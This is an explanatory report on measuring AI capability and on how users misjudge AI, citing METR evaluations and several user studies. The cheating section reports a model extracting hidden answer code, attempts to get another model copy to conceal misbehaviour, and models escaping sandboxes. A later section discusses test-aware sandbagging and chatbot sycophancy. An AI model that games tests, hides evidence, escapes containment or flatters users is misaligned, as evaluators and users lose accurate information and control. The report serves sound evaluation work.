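A model can fail because the instructions are unclear or the grader rejects a correct answer, which makes its score too low. A task with an easy loophole makes the score too high. When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally for reasons like these, and added 73 new ones.

The new suite changed the estimates even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide.

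Faulty tasks make high reliability especially hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model will appear only 98% reliable. Evaluators can find many faulty tasks by having people try them and by reading the transcripts of surprising failures. They should also read the transcripts of surprising successes, or they will correct only the errors that make models look worse.

### Cheating

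A model cheats on an evaluation when it raises its score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR reported that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways, with very different results.

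| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails honestly in 12 and cheats in 12. Its success rate is 20% (6 of 30) if cheating counts as failure, 33% (6 of 18) if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 60% (18 of 30) if cheating counts as success. Models probably cheat more on some tasks than on others, so the choice can change the slope of the curve as well as its height.

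METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The resulting score is about right if a model cheats only when it is stuck. But if it cheats because that's quicker, it might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the score is too low.

Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The model's ability to find such loopholes might still be useful to know about, but it is little evidence of how long a programming task the model can complete. The resulting estimate of more than 270 hours is also far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

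Discarding the attempts gives a fair score only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. All three also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, since undetected cheating counts as success in each. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

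The best protection is to keep answers and graders where the agent can't reach them, and to fix loopholes when they turn up. METR also uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should publish the instructions, along with the score under each way of counting cheating attempts.

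*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, their scores would be easier to interpret, but a low rate of detected cheating can also mean that a model has got better at hiding it. METR raised this concern about future models after GPT-5.6 Sol, because the incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

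Evaluators also need to check that the sandbox contained the model before they trust a score. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that models under test in 2026 left their sandboxes and reached outside systems. The ability to do this is evidence of skill in computer security, not of general intelligence.

### Tests that are too easy

A test can't measure the limits of a model that succeeds at nearly every task in it. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and two models have true horizons of 64 and 128 hours. With the simple curve from the earlier example, they would succeed at 89% and 94% of the eight-hour tasks. In 30 attempts, that is about 27 successes for one and 28 for the other, a difference too small to reliably show that the second model has a longer horizon.

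METR ran into this problem with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. When METR added the model to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The estimate is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take people several hours, but it can't reliably show whether the model's horizon was closer to 16 hours or to 50.

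Estimates near the ceiling also depend more on the statistical method's assumptions about the curve, because the model fails few tasks. METR (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier models.

The next model, Mythos 5, was even harder to measure. METR (2026) gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find out quickly what it could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. The transcripts were more informative, showing that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in a separate, more open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

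A ceiling usually makes the strongest models look weaker, or more alike, than they are. Harder tasks can fix this, but building them and measuring how long people take to do them is expensive. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

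METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model can score near the maximum on tasks that software can grade and still have plenty of room to improve on tasks that require judgement.

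### Leaked test items

If a model saw the test questions in training, its score partly measures memory. Evaluators call this contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for it in MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They ran three experiments on six models, all much older than GPT-6 Astra.

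In one experiment, researchers searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained both more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. They found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 67% (six questions), but the sample was only nine questions.

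The paper also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. The researchers calculated these figures, rather than measuring them, by multiplying each category's accuracy by its contamination rate and then by a fixed factor of 0.4.

Another experiment tested the effect of wording directly. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 100 other MMLU questions. One paraphrased the question, and the other referred to key people or things indirectly, so that it might say "the French emperor who lost at Waterloo" instead of "Napoleon".

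| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| **Average** | **61.5%** | **56.4%** | **54.5%** |

The average score drops by 7.0 percentage points from the original to the indirect wording, but the paper's breakdown by subject gives 11.5 points for what should be the same data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's score of 29% also looks wrong, because guessing among four options would score 25% and a strong reasoning model should do much better. The researchers may have had trouble extracting its answers.

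Even a reliable drop wouldn't prove contamination, because the new wording might be harder. Indirect wording adds a step, since the reader first has to work out who the emperor was. Giving both versions to people who had never seen the questions would show how much of the drop comes from the harder wording. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the paraphrases because it wrote them.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers hid either a wrong answer option or an important word in each of the 513 questions and asked the models to fill it in. They counted 72.5% of questions, on average, as showing signs of memorization. That is probably too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The exact text of a wrong answer is harder to guess, and the models reproduced it 14.2% of the time. Some wrong answers can also be guessed, such as the missing number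 in a regular series, but this is the study's best evidence that the models had already seen some of the questions.

Contamination, in which a model has trained on the test tasks or their answers, makes scores too high. It is especially misleading in an argument for general intelligence, because that argument depends on success at unfamiliar tasks. The main protection is to keep test tasks private, even during testing, so METR runs openly available models only through providers that don't keep its data. For a public test, evaluators can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls.

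### Models that know they are being tested

A model may recognize a test from its contents, such as an oddly tidy folder or an instruction that sounds like an exam question. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". METR doesn't say in its summary how often this happened or how it affected the score, so this is evidence that the problem exists but not of its size.

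Recognizing a test is not cheating, and it doesn't necessarily change the result. People usually know when they are taking an exam. The score becomes misleading if the model behaves differently in a test from how it behaves at work, and the error could go either way:

- **Too high:** the model checks its work more carefully than usual, or concentrates on what it expects the grader to check.
- **Too low:** the model suspects a trap and refuses a harmless request, or deliberately does badly because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions.

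Evaluators can test for this by giving a model the same task with and without the clues. In the earlier café test, one version might put the invoices in a folder called "evaluation_17" and the other in a folder called "March accounts". Everything else should be the same, because if the second folder were also messier, a lower score might only mean the task was harder.

Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but a model can notice that it is being tested without writing that down. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. It would also make reading the reasoning less useful as a check.

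### Scores that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can lack construct validity even when there is no cheating or contamination. Among children of different ages, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But shoe size doesn't help determine which of two ten-year-olds reads better.

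Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with language models. Researchers sometimes combine many benchmark scores to estimate a few underlying abilities, as psychologists do with people. But larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so an estimated ability can mostly reflect the model's size. Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than models based on size and scores alone.

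METR's time horizon curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and reanalyses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and treating them as equal progress overestimates the first. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

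METR's "time horizon" is also narrower than its name suggests, because the tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's January note, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. These figures are for 2025 models, and models have become much better at using computers since then, but they show that a long horizon in one domain doesn't imply a long one in another.

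Even within software, an automatic grader may check only part of what matters. In the SWE-bench benchmark, AI systems fix problems in real software projects and automated tests check the fixes. METR reported in March 2026 that many fixes that pass these tests would not be accepted into the projects. The score accurately measures how often a system passes the tests, but it overstates how often the system produces work a project would use.

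The best check is to compare the score with performance on the work it's supposed to predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this by giving six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Those scores may well show that they are the best models available, but not that they are good enough for the job.

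## How accurately people judge the AI they use

People who use AI for their own work see it do things that no benchmark covers, but their impressions can be wrong without their noticing. Several experiments have compared users' beliefs about an AI system with researchers' measurements, mostly of speed, accuracy or resemblance to a human. General intelligence is harder to observe than any of these, so users are unlikely to judge it more accurately.

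### METR's trial of experienced developers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster, and also asked them whether they thought it did. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial went like this:

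1. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add in their own project, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
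4. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and noted how long it took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.
5. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Source of the figure | Change in working time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
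| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that AI saved them about 20 minutes, but it added about 19. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. Even at the lower end, the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

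They could predict fairly well which tasks would take long, but not how AI would change the total time. The correlation between their forecasts for each task and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

This effect is hard to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in 90 minutes has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. The developers recorded the measured times themselves, task by task, and those notes contradicted the impression they had at the end. Anyone who wants to know whether AI saves them time would do better to keep such notes than to rely on memory, though they would also need to do some tasks without AI for comparison.

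The screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking that output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said using AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

The slowdown is weak evidence about productivity in late 2026, because the trial was small, the AI tools are long out of date, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues thought that even the tools of the time might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding about self-judgement should stay relevant for longer, because people change more slowly than models. But it may not apply to very large effects. A developer who thinks that AI cut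 a week's work to an afternoon could be wrong about how much time it saved, but is unlikely to be wrong that it saved time.

### How the follow-up trial went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

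METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the 10 who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

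The design also made AI look less useful than it was. Developers chose which tasks to submit, and each submitted task had a 50% chance of being assigned to the group without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six take nine hours each and four take two hours each. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer holds back the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial includes only the other six, and the saving appears to be 10%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit.

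The same thing happened with people. Some developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Others left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would also look faster than it was. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so it was unclear how many hours to count.

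METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time than its study measured, and that it was speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. METR bases this partly on conversations with the participants. Its first trial had shown this kind of evidence to be unreliable, but here it may well be better than the measurement, because a developer who refuses to do 20-hour tasks without AI has probably noticed a real benefit.

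Data from companies avoid the problem of held-back tasks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. To estimate the effects of AI coding assistants and agents, they used differences in when firms adopted them. Both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code, wrote more comments on it and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer may therefore be right that AI makes them faster and still overestimate how much it helps the team, because other people do some of the extra work.

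### What 349 technical workers reported

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May 2026. It asked how much AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced. The median answer for speed was that AI had made them three times as fast. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR worded the question.

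AI can speed up people's tasks more than it increases the value of their work, because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of two days. If the project barely needed the chart, the time saved adds little value. Someone who reports a large speed-up may be thinking mostly of such tasks.

METR looked closely at the seven people with the most extreme answers, who each claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions.

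| What METR concluded | People |
|---|---|
| Public examples of their work showed that they were overstating the increase | 2 |
| Their descriptions of what the AI did seemed doubtful | 2 |
| Their agents did do an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that its quantity had grown more than its value | 1 |
| They gave too little information to judge | 2 |

METR had no before-and-after measurements for these people, so its conclusions are also judgements, and it may have missed valuable work that wasn't public. But it found no clear case in which the claimed tenfold increase held up. Typical answers may have been less inflated, since the largest errors are likely to be among the extreme answers.

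The sample also wasn't representative. METR emailed some people with whom it had no personal connection or similar link, and only about 2% of them responded. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to take a long survey about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be more accurate because they know about the earlier trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it. METR leans towards the first explanation, but it has no measurement of its staff's productivity that could show which is right.

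Self-reports can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Models improved greatly over that period, so the share should have risen if the answers had depended only on what AI could do. Developers may have spent more time correcting AI output, become used to the help, or come to expect more from it. Different people may also have answered the survey.

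### Expectations of AI

People misjudge AI partly because they expect it to help. Researchers can study this by telling people they have AI assistance when they don't, much as doctors test a drug against a placebo. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) used this method with an ordinary computer mouse.

Each of 28 students used the same mouse in three rounds. In one round, the researchers described it as a normal mouse. In another, they said AI was predicting and smoothing the cursor's path. In the remaining round, they said AI was adjusting the mouse to the student's heart rate and sweat, and had the student rest a hand on a fake sensor. They also staged a small connection error to make the setup more convincing. The order of the rounds varied so that practice wouldn't favour one of them.

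The students clicked on targets of various sizes and distances. Fitts' law, a standard formula for such tasks, gives the difficulty of a target in bits as log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is its distance and *W* its width. A target 1 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(32), or 5 bits. Someone who manages 5.5 bits a second would need about 0.9 seconds to hit it.

| What the students believed | Expected performance (1–7) | Measured speed (bits per second) | Clicks that missed |
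|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mouse | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.0% |
| AI predicts the cursor's path | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.2% |
| AI responds to the body | 5.64 | 5.60 | 9.0% |

The students expected to do much better with AI, but their performance was practically the same. After each round they rated how hard the task had felt and how easy the mouse was to use, and those ratings didn't differ significantly either. So trying the mouse was enough to correct the ratings in this experiment, although a study of 28 people could have missed a small effect.

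The students were less accurate in the interviews at the end. Most said they had noticed the AI's support, and many described the mouse as smoother or faster. One credited the AI with making large hand movements unnecessary. None suspected deception, even when the researchers asked about it. This matters because user reports resemble the interviews much more than the questionnaires.

In other experiments, the effects lasted beyond the first impression. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles after hearing that an AI would adapt the difficulty to them. They rated their own performance more highly than people who expected no help did, but made about as many errors. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people with a fake AI system responded faster and performed better, even after the researchers had told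 them to expect it to do badly. A user who says "I worked faster with it" could therefore be right even if the AI did nothing.

People also expect too much from real AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied short tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

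| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Saving** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |

People predicted well how long the tasks would take without AI, but the tasks took twice as long as they predicted with it. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 48.7 seconds, more than people had predicted for the whole task. On the easiest versions of the tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone. These results come from an older model and tasks of under five minutes. Even a perfect model could save little time on such short tasks, because the user still has to type the question and read the answer.

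The companion study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found that people expected AI to save them about 68 seconds per task, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 17. AI actually saved an average of about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It also made the work feel easier, which the researchers suggest is one reason people overestimated the time saved. The developers METR studied may have made the same mistake.

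Using AI didn't correct these expectations. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone was faster on these easy tasks, but those who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that it was.

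### Attributing a mind to fluent text

People tend to see a mind behind fluent text. They did so even with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, and Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient may be a more recent example. If a model seems like a person, its users may also assume it has a person's general abilities.

The Turing test shows how people form such impressions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran one with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would choose the AI as the person about half the time.

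| AI system | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than they picked the actual human, but only when it played a character. The character was an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, usually writes fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Without the persona instructions, the model's rate fell by half. The model had the same underlying abilities in both cases, but the persona hid some of them.

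Most judges didn't test for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often explained their choice by the other party's writing style or the flow of the conversation, and some cited only a feeling. Judges who gave a lack of knowledge as their reason for choosing someone as human were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and doesn't directly measure its intelligence.

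A five-minute chat is a poor basis for judging a system's general abilities. ELIZA scored about as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o could write programs and summarize articles and ELIZA could do neither. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier test in which judges talked to one party at a time. They took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but recognized real people only 67% of the time.

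How others describe an AI also affects which mental abilities people think it has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a video that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, but they trusted the models' answers less than those who saw the tool video did (average ratings of 4.31 and 4.77). So attributing mental abilities to a model and trusting its answers are separate judgements, and a survey about one is weak evidence about the other.

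Surveys show that the public is becoming more willing to attribute consciousness to AI, though people still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026). These answers are hard to interpret because, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out, people can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Someone who says a chatbot "cares" may only mean that it writes kindly, just as people say a car "doesn't like" cold mornings.

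### Flattery

Chatbots can also flatter their users by praising them or agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. If a café owner asks a chatbot whether to open a second branch and is told the plan is shrewd, the owner may think more highly of both the plan and the chatbot.

Warning people about a chatbot's sycophancy seems to help only a little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no warning, and others saw one of three. The more explicit warnings described the chatbot as sycophantic or described how this could affect them.

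These two warnings had small effects, lowering trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. Even with a gap of 0.18, if we picked one person at random from those who saw no warning and one from those who saw one, the first would trust the chatbot's morals more only about 55% of the time. People who had read the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as everyone else, and the chatbot influenced them just as much.

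People may notice flattery but underestimate it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots shifted their stated opinions towards those of the people they were talking to. Participants noticed some of this shift but thought it was much smaller than the researchers had measured. They also didn't find a chatbot personalized to them significantly more sycophantic than a standard one. A user might therefore count a chatbot's agreement as independent support for an idea that the chatbot had partly adopted from them.

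Chatbots can also earn trust without taking the user's side. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that agreed with the user, opposed the user or gave a balanced view. Average trust ratings were 5.17 for the agreeing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. People credited the opposing chatbot with good reasoning but trusted it least, so trust in a model can be a poor indicator of how good people think its reasoning is.

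These experiments measured trust and changes of opinion, not estimates of the model's intelligence. It's reasonable to suspect that users rate a model as more intelligent when it praises their ideas, but these results don't show how much more.

### When people judge well, and when they underrate AI

People judge AI much better when they can find out whether it was right. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Before learning which answers were correct, they rated the correct ones barely more accurate than the incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63 on average). Once they knew, correctness affected their opinions more than any other factor in the study. This suggests that people care about accuracy and that their main problem is detecting it.

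Many experts can tell whether a model solved a particular problem in their own field. A programmer can run the code and often see within seconds whether it crashes, and a mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof. The developers in METR's study could tell whether a bug was gone, and they forecast the relative length of their tasks fairly well, probably because years of work had shown them how long such tasks take. But their work gave them no comparable feedback on how much time AI saved, and they misjudged it.

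Expertise without such feedback helps less reliably. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models were better at detecting AI, as were those who had played more rounds of the test. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 test, however, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted success. The machine learning experts in METR's first trial also made worse forecasts than the developers, even though METR offered to pay the experts for accuracy. The developers had the advantage of knowing the projects.

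Users can also underrate an AI. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) offered people a choice between two models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some people also saw an energy label that favoured the three-star model. Both were secretly OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Among those who saw the energy label, 105 chose the five-star option and 68 chose the three-star one.

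| | Chose five stars | Chose three stars |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Median perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |

People who thought they were using the weaker model gave it lower ratings, which suggests that low expectations can make an AI look worse. But they had chosen the option themselves, and people who care about energy use might be stricter judges. Assigning the stars at random would show how much of the difference comes from the label. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also argues that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, and expectations can raise or lower ratings.

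Judges in the Turing tests also underestimated how well an AI can play a character when they took GPT-4.5 for a person because it seemed too casual or ignorant to be an AI. They had a fixed idea of how AI writes, and a short prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 write differently.

Finally, an accurate impression can become wrong within a year. A developer who took part in METR's first trial and learned from the results that AI had slowed them down had good evidence about the tools of early 2025. Anyone still relying on that evidence at the end of 2026 is probably underestimating what AI can do for them.

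## What a user's report can establish, and how to test it

One verified report can prove an existence claim, even if the user who made it is a poor judge of AI in general. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept this even for closed models, which outsiders can use only through a chat window or a similar service. But they consider closed models unsuitable for most evaluations, partly because a company can change or withdraw a model at any time. Between March and June 2023, for example, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60%.

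Suppose the café owner posts, "I typed in the rules of a card game my daughter made up last week, and by the third hand the AI was beating all of us. It can learn anything." To verify the story about the game, a reader would need the whole conversation and some assurance that nobody suggested moves. The reader would then know that the model had learned a new card game once, but not how often it learns such games. The claim that it can learn anything would still have almost no support.

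### How much one transcript should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift belief from one explanation to another. In its odds form, it is

P(G | E) / P(N | E) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | N)]

- G is the hypothesis that the system is general and can learn many unfamiliar kinds of task.
- N is the hypothesis that it is narrow, which here means good at card games and little else.
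- E is the evidence, in this case the transcript of the model winning.
- P(G) / P(N) is the prior odds, or how much more likely G seemed than N before the transcript.
- P(E | G) / P(E | N) is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a general system is to produce such a transcript than a narrow one.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the system is general, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). A general system would win the daughter's game 90% of the time. A narrow one would win 75% of the time, because home-made card games mostly reuse tricks, trumps and matching suits. The likelihood ratio for a win is 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2, so a win should raise the odds to 0.3 and the reader's belief from 20% to 23%.

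These percentages are guesses, but if a narrow system would win 75% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.75, however impressive the transcript is, so the belief can't rise above 25%. Evidence is much stronger when a narrow system would rarely produce it. Suppose the model also drew up a workable staff rota and worked out why the coffee machine kept tripping the fuse. If a general system would manage all this 60% of the time and a card specialist 3% of the time, the ratio is 20, the new odds are 5 to 1, and the belief should rise to 83%.

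### Selection among a billion users

That calculation assumes the reader picked the café owner in advance. Readers usually hear about a report because it was striking, and a great many users might have a striking one to give. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If an episode happens to one ChatGPT user in a million each week, that makes about 1,200 striking stories a week.

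Suppose this is the rate for a general system, and the same episode is a hundred times rarer with a narrow one. If a user picked in advance reported such an episode, the likelihood ratio would be 100, which is strong evidence that the system is general. But the narrow system would still produce about 12 such stories a week, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%. A reader who knows only that somebody posted such a story has learned almost nothing about which kind of system it is, because a story was practically certain either way. A count of all the episodes would distinguish the general system, with 1,200 a week, from the narrow one, with 12, but readers see only the few that spread.

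Selection doesn't weaken a claim that something exists if people can check it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that other people verified it by computer within a day. The counterexample would be just as valid if it had taken a million attempts, though the number of attempts would matter a lot to anyone hoping to do the same with another conjecture.

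### What a run of successes shows

Some users report a streak instead of a single success. If a system succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/*n*. This limit is the failure rate *f* above which such a streak would be surprising, meaning that its probability, (1 − *f*)^*n*, would be below 5%. Setting the probability to 5% gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

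| Successes without a failure | Exact upper limit of the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

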